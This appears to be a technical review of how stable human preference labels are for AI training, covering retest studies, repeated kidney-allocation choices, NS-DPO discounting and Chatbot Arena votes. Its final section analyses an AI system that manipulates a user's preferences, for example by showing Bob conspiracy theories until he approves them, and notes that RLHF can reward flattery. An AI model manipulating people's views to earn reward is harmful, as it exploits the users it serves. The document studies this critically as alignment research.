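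A more technical objection is that statisticians already model noisy labels with separate terms for each rater and each item. The reply, which seems right, is that the four types need different treatment, and that one general noise term can't separate a rater with no opinion from one whose opinion depends on the wording. But sorting real labels into the four types is also difficult, because it requires repeated or reworded items, which most datasets lack.

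Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and depend on content and wording. This argument is only partly convincing, since a rater can pass an occasional check and still click carelessly through a string of greetings. The researchers acknowledge that they can't observe what raters were thinking. Careless labels and non-attitudes are equally useless for training, but paying for more careful raters would prevent only the careless labels.

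They also accept that human feedback may matter less as automatic checks spread, but expect it to remain important for safety, personalization and evaluation.

### Asking again on purpose

Retesting people directly avoids most of the problems with searching old data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, retested ten people after three days. They judged the same pairs of replies without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

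This result is further from chance than a comparison with a coin toss suggests, because raters could also answer "about the same", which counted as a change if they had chosen a side before. In the main data, they gave that answer 18% of the time. Someone who answered at random with that share of ties would match an earlier choice about 41% of the time. But 75 comparisons is a small sample. Treating them as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because only ten people took part.

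Other tasks have produced higher figures, though these depend on how researchers count a match. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, the eight raters repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, or 67 to 79%. No rating moved by more than one point, so counting ratings within one point as matches would give 100%. A small shift can matter more for preference pairs, because moving from "slightly better" to "slightly worse" reverses the label.

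### What makes raters more or less consistent

*Strength of preference.* In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had first called a reply "much better" chose it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance, since the groups had only 46 and 29 comparisons. The researchers trained and tested their reward model on only the strong preferences. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the close calls, and raters still changed their minds about roughly a quarter of the strong preferences.

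Raters are more consistent when the task has clear rules. For *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert marked the grammar of medieval Latin documents, which often repeat the same phrases. The expert gave repeated phrases the same analysis at least 99.3% of the time, even after weeks or months. The study treats this as an upper limit, since repetitive text is the easiest to label consistently.

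Interpretation is much less stable. The expert who relabelled Sumerian myths for Shvets was much more consistent about where each episode began (kappa of 0.47 to 0.73) than about what to call it. The same person can therefore be fairly reliable on one question about a text and unreliable on another.

To study the effect of practice, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, asked 25 people to identify 20 techniques of social influence in dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again. On average, they kept 65% of their original labels. They kept 75% for "door-in-the-face", which means making an excessive request first so that the real one seems modest, but only 41% for the vaguer "liking". Psychologists and communication experts agreed with their own earlier labels more than the other raters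 did. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, was 0.51, compared with 0.39 for the others.

Some of these changes may have been improvements. Language models given 30 examples with the later labels scored 0.536 on the main set of dialogues, against 0.521 with the earlier labels, where the score measures the overlap between the techniques identified by the model and by the raters. However, the same raters had labelled the main set after their first round and a question-and-answer session. The later labels may have worked better because they followed the same habits as the main set's labels, whether or not those habits were more accurate.

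Long labelling jobs can also make raters worse. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement between the students fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of them increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, as if labelling without thinking. Because the study measured agreement between different people, it doesn't show how often each student would have given the same tweet the same label twice, but it is still a reason to be wary of labels from the end of a long job.

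Raters can become more sensitive as well. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two experienced researchers marked which uses of "rather than" annoyed them in papers on natural language processing (NLP). One found 11.5% of the uses in recent papers annoying in the main set, and 17.9% in another set labelled later. This researcher reported noticing the phrase more with exposure.

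### How far to trust a single label

A retest rate can be turned into an estimate of how reliable one label is. Suppose a rater has a usual choice between two replies and departs from it 20% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two answers match if both follow the usual choice or both depart from it:

$$0.8^2+0.2^2=0.64+0.04=68\%$$

This happens to equal the result of the three-day retest. A single label would then be right 80% of the time, where "right" means only that it matches the rater's usual choice. If she answers three times and the developer takes the majority, the label is right when all three answers follow her usual choice or exactly two do:

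$$0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2=0.512+0.384=89.6\%$$

The calculation also works in reverse. If a is the retest agreement and p the chance that one label is right, then p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. Applying this to the retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and ignoring ties, gives:

| First answer | Retest agreement | One label right | Majority of three right | Majority of five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
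| Slightly better | 58.6% | 71% | 79% | 85% |
| All | 68.0% | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Much better | 73.9% | 85% | 94% | 97% |

A developer with a budget of 300 judgments can label 300 pairs once or 100 pairs three times. Labeling more pairs may well be better for training, since errors on similar pairs partly cancel out. Repeated labels have a clear advantage for testing, because a reward model that always predicted the rater's usual choice would score 80% against single labels but 89.6% against the majority of three labels.

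These estimates rely on assumptions that often fail. One is that raters waver equally on every pair. Suppose a rater is completely certain about 36% of pairs and answers at random on the other 64%. Her retest agreement is still 68%, because she matches herself on all of the first group and half of the second. But she has no usual choice on the second group, so a majority of three labels is no more accurate than one. If a random answer counts as half right, the accuracy of a single label is between 68% and 80% for any mixture of steady and shaky pairs with 68% agreement.

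The rater's repeated answers may also not be independent. If she remembers and copies her earlier answer half the time, and otherwise answers afresh, retest agreement rises from 68% to 84%, although each label is still right only 80% of the time. Asking her three times in one afternoon could therefore produce the same mistake three times. And if her preference has changed, or if something such as the wording of the reactor prompts biases her the same way each time, a majority vote will produce the wrong answer.

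Labels from different people can give a consistent overall result even when individual labels are unreliable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests where people prefer advertisements in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves and compared the preferences found in each half. Reliability was 0.966 when the ads were unlabelled and 0.975 when they were labelled, where 1 would be perfect. That may be enough for a developer who wants to know what people generally prefer. But it gives little evidence about whether any one person would repeat a choice, which matters more to a developer adapting a chatbot to that person.

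### Hidden repeats

The cheapest way to measure consistency in a new dataset is to show raters some items twice without telling them. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before the repeat and preferably in a different session. In their example, five people each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 per rating. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 ratings and raises the cost from $5,000 to $5,250.

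They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. This is enough to catch someone who clicks at random between two replies, since they would match 16 or more of 20 earlier answers less than 1% of the time. It is too few to rank honest raters. For a rater who matches 16 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true match rate is about 58% to 92%. With 80 matches out of 100, it narrows to about 71% to 87%.

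Swapping the two replies on the second showing makes the test more informative. A rater who always picks the reply on the left would agree with herself every time if the order stayed the same, but never if it were reversed.

Repeated items can also show whether a rater's judgments change during a long job. Zamaraeva and colleagues took 40 items from early in each batch and showed them again later under new identifiers. In the main set, one researcher gave the same label 76% of the time and the other 84%, while the two agreed with each other on 74% of items. Much of the disagreement seems to come from a difference in taste, which more careful labelling would not remove. The raw percentages overstate consistency, though, because both researchers considered most uses acceptable, so many labels would have matched by chance.

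Once a developer has estimated each rater's reliability, they can give more weight to labels from more reliable raters. Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA*, present software that scores raters on how well they agree with themselves and with others. In an earlier study by members of the team, using these scores to combine labels and weight the training examples raised a text classifier's F1 score from 0.691 to 0.740. Scores based on self-agreement alone also improved the classifier. For preference data, self-agreement may be the safer measure, because a score based on agreement with others gives less weight to a person with stable but unusual tastes.

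## Kidney allocation choices repeated over two weeks

Most retests ask a rater the same question twice, which is too few times to tell wavering from a changed preference. Researchers based mainly at Duke University have asked people the same moral question up to ten times within two weeks. They describe two hypothetical patients and ask which one should receive the only available kidney.

Answers like these can end up in software. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work that used people's judgments to set the tie-breaking weights in a kidney exchange algorithm. Researchers usually collect such judgments only once per person, so the software relies on that one answer even if the person would have answered differently the following week.

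### Easy and hard pairs

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran two small studies with up to ten sessions per person. Some pairs of patients reappeared in every session in a different layout. When one patient was the obvious choice, people gave the same answer nearly every time. On controversial pairs, they changed their answer 10 to 18% of the time on average, though individuals varied widely. They changed their answers more often when they found the decision difficult and took longer over it.

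Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with many more people. They recruited 1,410 participants through the survey company Qualtrics for up to five sessions, each lasting about 22 minutes and usually about two days apart. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the side of the screen on which each patient appeared, so that people would be less likely to recognise a pair. Three of the six pairs were:

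| Feature | Lopsided pair (A / B) | Partly tied pair (A / B) | Evenly split pair (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 0 / 2 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| Years of life gained | 15 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 15 |
| Years on waiting list | 1 / 7 | 5 / 5 | 9 / 7 |
| Weekly working hours after transplant | 20 / 30 | 20 / 20 | 40 / 30 |
| Drinks per day before diagnosis | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Past serious crimes | 2 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |
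| Weight | Morbidly obese / normal | Obese / normal | Normal / underweight |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 10% / 3% | 5% / 5% | 2% / 1% |

Patient A's only advantage in the lopsided pair is five more years of life gained. Each patient has two advantages in the partly tied pair and four in the evenly split pair.

Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, only 404 completed at least three valid sessions, and 132 completed all five. The results come from those 404 people, who were 29% of the original recruits. People who keep coming back to a survey are probably more conscientious than those who drop out, so the study may understate how often people in general change their answers.

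The 404 participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent on lopsided pairs.

### Response stability

These percentages come from a measure that Keswani and colleagues call *response stability*:

$$\text{response stability}=\frac{\text{number of times the person chose their usual patient}}{\text{number of times the person saw the pair}}$$

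Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten scores 0.8. But a developer who compared two of her ten answers at random would find a contradiction 36% of the time (in 16 of the 45 possible pairs), slightly more than the 32% in the three-day retest of chatbot replies. Someone who chose by tossing a coin ten times would score 0.62 on average, because one side usually comes up more often, so 0.8 is only about halfway between random choice and perfect consistency.

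Response stability also does not depend on the order of the answers. A person who picks A eight times and then B twice scores 0.8, the same as a person whose two Bs are scattered among the As, but only the first pattern suggests a change of mind.

The study's design helps with this problem because each pair appeared twice in every session. Few people change their values within 22 minutes, so contradictions within a session are a fair estimate of wavering. Any extra contradictions between sessions would point to a slower change. The comparison would be imperfect because people may remember an answer from ten minutes earlier. The response stability score combines both kinds of repeat, but Keswani and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could separate them.

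### Model stability

To find out whether people's way of deciding had changed, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The model weights each feature, adds up each patient's points, and predicts that the person will choose the patient with the higher total. The researchers then used the models from two sessions to predict choices for the same 10,000 random pairs of patients. *Model stability* is the agreement between these predictions, corrected for chance using the Cohen's kappa formula. If the two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.7.

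Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (rank correlation −0.12). It is still one of the study's better signs that preferences really changed. If people were only wavering, and wavered equally in every session, models from sessions a week apart would agree as well as models from sessions two days apart.

A low score for one person is much weaker evidence. Sixty choices give only rough estimates of eight weights, so a person with fixed values who sometimes answers carelessly will get a somewhat different model in each session.

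### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues divided people into four groups by splitting them at the median on both measures. They used *entropy*, a measure of how many features a person's choices depend on, to describe how each group decided. If s_k is feature k's share of total influence, entropy is −Σ s_k ln s_k. It is 0 when one feature decides everything and 2.08 when all eight count equally.

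| Repeated answers | Session models | People | Features used | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Few, and fewer over time | Growing reliance on the most important feature |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | More at the start, then fewer | Growing reliance on the most important feature |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Many throughout | Little change in values, but weighing many features makes answers waver |
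| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | The most, throughout | Large changes in the weight given to each feature, or erratic answers |

They argue that the instability is more than random noise because it was higher on difficult pairs, among people who used many features, and among people who took longer to answer. The link with difficulty is weak evidence, because under the Bradley-Terry model even a person with fixed preferences chooses the lower-scored option more often when the two scores are closer. Random noise alone would therefore produce more changed answers on close pairs, as happened in this study.

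The evidence for changing values in the largest group has a similar weakness. Keswani and colleagues measured how far each person's feature weights had moved since the first session by adding up squared changes. In this group, the total rose strongly from session to session (a correlation of 0.74). But squared changes are never negative, so the total can't fall for anyone. It would also rise for a person whose values never changed, because each session's weights are only estimates. This group answered faster than the other group with unsteady answers, which would fit hurried clicking as well as changing values.

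Dropout may also have affected who ended up in which group. The formula for a person's overall model stability adds the scores for each pair of consecutive sessions instead of averaging them. If every score were 0.7, a person who completed three sessions would total 1.4 from two scores, while a person who completed five would total 2.8 from four. Unless the researchers corrected for this, the method would tend to class people as less steady because they left early.

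The drop in entropy among people with steady answers is harder to attribute to noise, because random errors should not make people rely on fewer and fewer features. These participants seem to have simplified their decisions, though the data can't show why.

### How instability affected trained models

Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on each person's own choices and tested them on choices they had held back. A network based on the Bradley-Terry model had an error rate 0.16 higher, on average, for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. A second type of network gave similar results. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on everyone's choices together. This shrank the gap between the two groups to 0.05, but GPT-2 made more errors than the personal networks in all four groups.

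Wavering could produce the larger gap even if no one's values changed. A model that perfectly predicts a person's usual choices is still wrong whenever that person chooses differently. If one person did this 4% of the time and another 20%, the gap would be 0.16.

A better test of change is whether errors increase as the training data gets older. The researchers trained a network on each person's choices from a single session and tested it on later sessions. For people who were unsteady on both measures, the error rate rose significantly with the number of questions since training when the training data came from the first, third or fourth session. With data from the second session, the rise fell just short of significance.

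The rise was small compared with the errors that were there from the start. For networks trained on the first session, the paper's regression implies roughly these error rates, if its logarithms are natural ones:

| Group | 10 questions after training | 240 questions after training |
|---|---|---|
| Steady on both measures | 15% | 17% |
| Unsteady on both measures | 27% | 31% |

The gap between the groups was already 12 points after ten questions and grew to only about 14. Changing preferences may not explain all of this growth. If people became tired and answered more carelessly in later sessions, errors would rise even if their values stayed the same. The later results also exclude people who had dropped out.

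Knowing how stable a person's choices are doesn't necessarily help a model predict them. Sheraz and colleagues trained models on two datasets from a Duke survey with the same kind of repeated kidney choices, one with 30 participants and one with 80. They gave the models each person's stability score as an extra input. Across six comparisons, accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +0.2 percentage points, from a baseline of 87 to 92%. These differences are too small to support the potential that Sheraz and colleagues see in the approach. A stability score may help a developer judge how far to trust a person's answer, but it doesn't indicate which patient she would choose.

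### What a third answer can reveal

Asking a third time helps to separate wavering from lasting change. Suppose a person chooses A with probability p each time, independently of her earlier answers. She can change her answer by going from A to B or from B to A, and each sequence has probability p(1 − p). After going from A to B, she returns to A with probability p. After going from B to A, she returns to B with probability 1 − p. The two sequences are equally likely, so the chance that she reverses a change at the next asking is

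$$\frac{p+(1-p)}{2}=\frac{1}{2}$$

The result is the same for every value of p. About half of the changes should disappear the next time people are asked if they are only wavering, but nearly all should remain if they have changed their minds for good.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people a different kind of moral question, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated six such dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They all answered again about a week later, and 241 of them answered a third time a week after that. Between the first two rounds, 49% of ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not".

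People who crossed the midpoint on a dilemma had nearly five times the usual odds of crossing it again in the next round. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take this as evidence that the changes generally did not last. But only 12% of all ratings crossed the midpoint between the second and third rounds, so five times the odds means that very roughly a third of the people who had crossed went back. The estimate is rough partly because the researchers' statistical model adjusts for differences between people and dilemmas. If people were only wavering, we would expect half to go back, so some of the changes may have lasted.

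Even lasting changes need not come from reflection. In the third round, 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. These participants accounted for 19% of the midpoint crossings between the first two rounds, barely more than their share of the sample. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflective thinking also barely predicted who would change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people often misjudge the reasons for their own decisions, but the results suggest that only a small share of the changes came from reasoning.

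### Earlier answer, later answer or neither

Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier judgment, the later one, neither, or some combination when a person's moral judgments change. They answer that it depends on why the judgments changed.

A participant might weigh all eight features in the evenly split pair and pick patient A in the first session, but by the fifth look only at the years of life gained and pick B. After hundreds of comparisons, she may have concluded that a scarce kidney should go to the patient who will live longest with it. Or she may be tired of reading eight rows of facts and have found a shortcut. A developer should follow the later answer if the participant has thought it through, and the earlier one if she is tired. But her choices are the same in both cases, so the developer can't distinguish them from the choices alone. Response times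 are little help, because people speed up both when they have made up their minds and when they have stopped paying attention.

Some evidence favours later answers. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024), 308 people chose from 15 sets of money lotteries five times, without feedback. By the last round, 57.5% of them made choices that fitted a single consistent ranking of the lotteries, nearly twice as many as in the first round. Participants also decided faster, so quicker answers aren't always worse. But those who became consistent had higher cognitive ability, so practice may not improve everyone's later answers. Consistency is also a weak test of a moral judgment, because a person who always gives the kidney to the heavier drinker would pass it.

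Later judgments deserve more weight when people have learned something since the earlier ones. According to *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people who judge an AI's response after acting on it can take the consequences into account, whereas immediate feedback may depend too much on surface qualities. The participants making kidney allocation choices had no consequences to learn from, because the patients were invented.

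Sometimes neither of two conflicting answers should be followed. A participant who thinks two patients have equal claims must still choose one, and may choose the other next time without having changed her mind. About a quarter of Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants chose consistently through all five rounds, and about half of those were indifferent between at least two lotteries. But not every contradiction should be treated as indifference, because some may be mistakes or real changes of mind.

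| Why the answers differ | Answer to follow | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Wavering around a steady preference | The usual answer across all sessions | Several repeats close together |
| Reflection | The latest | Stated reasons, and no return to the old answer |
| Fatigue | The earlier | A return to the old answer after a rest |
| Equal claims | A tie | An option to call the patients equal |

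Existing training methods tend to assume one of these causes from the start. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats a changed label as an error whose likelihood depends on the pair being compared. Other methods give newer answers more weight, which makes sense if people changed their answers after reflection but would be a mistake if they changed them because of fatigue. Keswani and colleagues think their participants changed their answers for several reasons, in which case no single method would suit all of them.

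The study is better suited to finding wavering and fatigue than lasting changes in values, because participants who completed all five sessions took about eight days on average, and few people revise their moral views that quickly. The participants were also members of the public judging imaginary cases. Doctors who make real transplant decisions might answer more consistently, or change their views over years of seeing the results.

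Developers could learn more by asking people about their conflicting answers. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which principles of rational choice they wanted to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When people broke a principle they had chosen, the researchers let them reconsider, and many revised their choice to fit the principle. A kidney survey could likewise show a participant that she chose A on Monday and B on Friday, and ask which answer she stands by. Some participants would pick one just to appear consistent, so an option to keep both answers would be useful.

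Interviews can provide more detail. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), several of the same researchers discussed three kidney comparisons with each participant. But people's accounts of how they decide can also be wrong. Keswani and colleagues asked those who had finished all five sessions to rate the importance of each feature. The people with the steadiest answers gave the ratings that least matched their choices, because they called more features important than their choices reflected.

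## Training on dated judgments when preferences change

The kidney study was too short to capture many lasting changes in values, but a preference dataset can span years. If a developer has kept the date of every judgment, training can account for the dates. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) adapts DPO to give older pairs less weight.

### Discounting older pairs

In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, a response has one score for all time. Son and colleagues let the score vary with the date, so the chance that a rater prefers A to B at time t is σ(r(x, A, t) − r(x, B, t)). The developer wants the scores for the present, time T, but has only judgments from earlier periods. *Non-Stationary DPO* (NS-DPO) estimates the present scores by multiplying each pair's DPO loss by a discount:

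$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NS}}=-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma(h_i)$$

Here h_i is the gap between the two responses in pair i, calculated as in standard DPO, and t_i is the period in which the rater judged them. The developer sets γ between 0 and 1. The newest pairs, from period T − 1, get full weight. With γ at 0.9, a pair ten periods older gets 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of that weight, and a pair 50 periods older gets about 0.5%. As γ approaches 1, the loss approaches the standard DPO loss.

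Suppose raters compare a long answer with a short one equally often in each of 100 months. For the first 80 months, 80% of them prefer the long answer. Then tastes change, and for the last 20 months 80% prefer the short one. The table shows what a Bradley-Terry model would learn from all 100 months.

| γ | Weight of a pair ten months older than the newest | Share of total weight from the last 20 months | Estimated chance that a rater now prefers the short answer | Effective months of data |
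|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 100% | 20% | 32% | 100 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 29% | 37% | 92 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 65% | 59% | 39 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 88% | 73% | 19 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 99% | 79% | 9 |

The correct estimate is 80%. Without a discount, the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order, and a mild discount barely helps. A strong discount brings the estimate close to 80% but increases its random error. The last column gives the number of equally weighted months that would produce the same random error.

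The discount is also the same for every subject. With a discount factor of 0.9 per month, a two-year-old label gets 8% of the weight of a new one, whether it concerns slang or the boiling point of water.

### Simulated drift

In all their experiments, Son and colleagues simulated the drift in preferences instead of using data from real people who changed their minds. They spread pairs over 100 time steps, changed the source of the labels along the way, and tested each trained model on labels from the last source. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model ordered correctly.

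| Material | How the labels changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical toy problem | The weights behind the choices shifted gradually | NS-DPO above 80% for γ from 0.5 to 0.97, DPO clearly worse |
| Survey questions on global issues | US opinions gave way gradually to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | NS-DPO above 60%, DPO around 55% |
| General chatbot prompts | One reward model supplied the labels up to a set step, another after it | NS-DPO ahead by up to about 20 points |
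| Prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data | A score for helpfulness gave way to a score for safety | NS-DPO ahead by up to about 20 points after a sudden change and over 10 after a gradual one |

The last three experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot. Besides DPO, the researchers compared NS-DPO with IPO, a variant of DPO that uses a different loss, and with a version of DPO that had the time step written into each prompt. Neither handled the drift well. The researchers tested training only on a window of recent pairs, but only in the toy problem. A window covering just the period after the drift had ended eventually did as well as NS-DPO, though it took longer to train. A window that reached further back did worse. The same comparison with a language model would have been useful, since most developers would try dropping old data first.

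The simulated changes were also very large. In some runs, the old and new labels disagreed on every pair. Son and colleagues note that ordinary DPO did about as well as their method when the labels disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, although they report an advantage for their method at 70% on the harmlessness prompts when the change came late. People in the kidney study changed their answers far less often than that.

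On the harmlessness prompts, the researchers also set γ with a formula that includes the date of the change, which they knew because they had chosen it. A developer with real data would have to guess the date, and the table above shows how much the results depend on that guess.

### The cost when preferences have not changed

If tastes had stayed the same for all 100 months, every old pair would still be good evidence and the discount would only discard useful information. With γ at 0.9, the random error in the estimate would be about 2.3 times as large as without a discount.

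Son and colleagues' theory shows a similar drawback. For a simplified linear model, they prove an upper limit on how far the trained policy's reward falls short of the best possible. The limit shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of pairs, whereas standard methods for fixed preferences achieve n^(−1/2). Halving the limit therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. These are worst-case guarantees, so the difference in practice may be smaller. The proof also sets γ using an upper bound on the total drift, and the developer must know that bound in advance.

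In their one language-model test without drift, NS-DPO matched DPO. They conclude that a developer who doesn't know whether preferences have drifted can use it without harm, but one test isn't enough to support that. Their chatbot experiments of this kind used 10,000 pairs and a γ of 0.95, which leaves the equivalent of about 3,900 equally weighted pairs, and that may have been plenty. The same weighting would leave a team with 500 pairs the equivalent of about 190. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, where the judge's standard never changed, the best policies came from keeping every old comparison at full weight.

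Later work still relies on artificial drift. *PEARL* (2026) studies the case where only some users change. In one test, the rewards of 75% of simulated users gradually reversed over three rounds of training and then stayed fixed. By the tenth round, the method was 3.6 points ahead of a simpler one that never explored. The paper leaves out drift that continues at a steady rate, on the grounds that real preferences settle after a transition.

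### Dated votes on unchanged models

Real votes from Chatbot Arena give some reason to doubt that preferences settle so quickly. On this public website, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed.

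For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The overall average was 17.1%. The share was 6.5 points above its starting level by December 2023 and 17.8 points above it by August 2024, and showed no sign of levelling off. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both years.

Visitors' choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, when visitors cast 92% of the votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. The 95% confidence interval allows for a change of at most 1.9 points in either direction over more than seven months, while outright rejections rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share fell in 2023, but the votes from that year were few and covered a small set of early models.

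Chen and colleagues compared votes cast more than a month apart from the same network address on the same pair of models. Rejections rose by 2.3 points a month, so a changing crowd of voters doesn't explain the harsher verdicts. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher in their first recorded vote. The researchers suggest that people judge an answer against the AI they are used to, which kept improving.

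They also controlled for the language, length and difficulty of the prompts, and for changes to the website. But their data did not include the text of the prompts, so they could not check how people judged an identical answer at two dates. Visitors may have asked harder questions in ways the controls missed. The votes also cannot show whether people demanded more or noticed more mistakes.

An "acceptable" label from 2023 reflects a more lenient standard than the same label from 2024, but a judgment that A is better than B seems to keep its meaning longer. Discounting such comparisons over these months might therefore have sacrificed data for little benefit. This is only an inference, because Chen and colleagues trained no models and did not test NS-DPO. A stable average can also hide opposite changes. Voters could have come to prefer shorter recipes and longer explanations of code without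 changing the stronger model's overall share.

Their remedy for absolute verdicts is to keep the old data and correct it. Suppose the rejection rate for one unchanged model's answers rises from 15% to 25% between January and June, while the rate on pairs without that model rises by 9 points. Subtracting this shared rise leaves 1 point unexplained. Across 18 models, the correction reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. It requires a developer to keep some old models in use and keep asking people to judge their answers.

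The kidney data from Keswani and colleagues would allow a small test of discounting on real people, though over days instead of years.

### When the system changes what people want

NS-DPO follows people's newest preferences, wherever they came from. That is a problem if the AI system itself produced the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with a *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent whose actions change its surroundings and earn rewards from one fixed function. The dynamic version adds θ, the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action a can change both the situation s and the person:

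$$(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1})\sim\mathcal{T}(\cdot\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

Every state of mind has its own reward function, R_θ. The same action can therefore score differently under a person's earlier and later reward functions, and the developer has to choose which score to use.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every conspiracy theory +100 and would have wanted the first one too. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his original views. The table compares two policies over five steps, with doing nothing scored as 0.

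| Whose preferences score the actions | Objective | Always show conspiracies | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | Σ R_θ₀ | −500 | 0 |
| Bob's at each moment | Σ R_θₜ | +300 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | Σ R_θ_H | +500 | 0 |

Optimizing for Bob's *initial preferences* protects him here, but only because he did not start out as a conspiracy theorist. If he had, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories and would pull him back in if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Optimizing for initial preferences can also make a person miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

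A system that plans ahead using a person's *current preferences* at each moment will accept a loss now to make the person easier to please later. With Bob, the gains equal the loss after two steps and exceed it from the third. This happens even though using current preferences sounds more respectful, since each moment counts as the person experiences it. Having the system plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives but not all, because clickbait brings an immediate gain and the loss of trust comes later.

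Optimizing for *final preferences* gives the system the most freedom to manipulate people, although these preferences have the benefit of hindsight. Even if the system could act only once, it would score highest by showing Bob a conspiracy theory, because he would approve afterwards. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF similar to this objective. Raters judge a response after reading it, when flattery or false confidence may already have swayed them.

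Discounting old judgments could make such influence harder to correct. If a chatbot had turned many users into conspiracy theorists last month, the newest labels would favour conspiracies, and NS-DPO would give those labels the most weight, even though labels from before the influence would be a better guide. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that when a reward model is retrained at intervals, people whose preferences the system has already shaped may ask for more of the same.

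The scores alone aren't enough to decide which preferences should count. A child who resists piano lessons at first and later loves them could have exactly the same scores as the person in the conspiracy theory example, yet many people would want the piano teacher to persist.

### Acceptable influence

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. One of their own proposals, *ParetoUD*, allows a policy π only if every possible version of the person considers it at least as good as having no help from the system:

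$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for all }\theta$$

EU is expected total reward, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that cannot be made better for one version of the person without becoming worse for another. Bob's original self objects to every conspiracy theory, so the system must do nothing. Carroll and colleagues concede that the system will have to do nothing in many settings.

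They also assume that the developer knows all the reward functions and can work out what would have happened without the system. Neither assumption is realistic, but they argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because choosing between earlier and later selves is hard even with perfect information. They are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without solving this problem.

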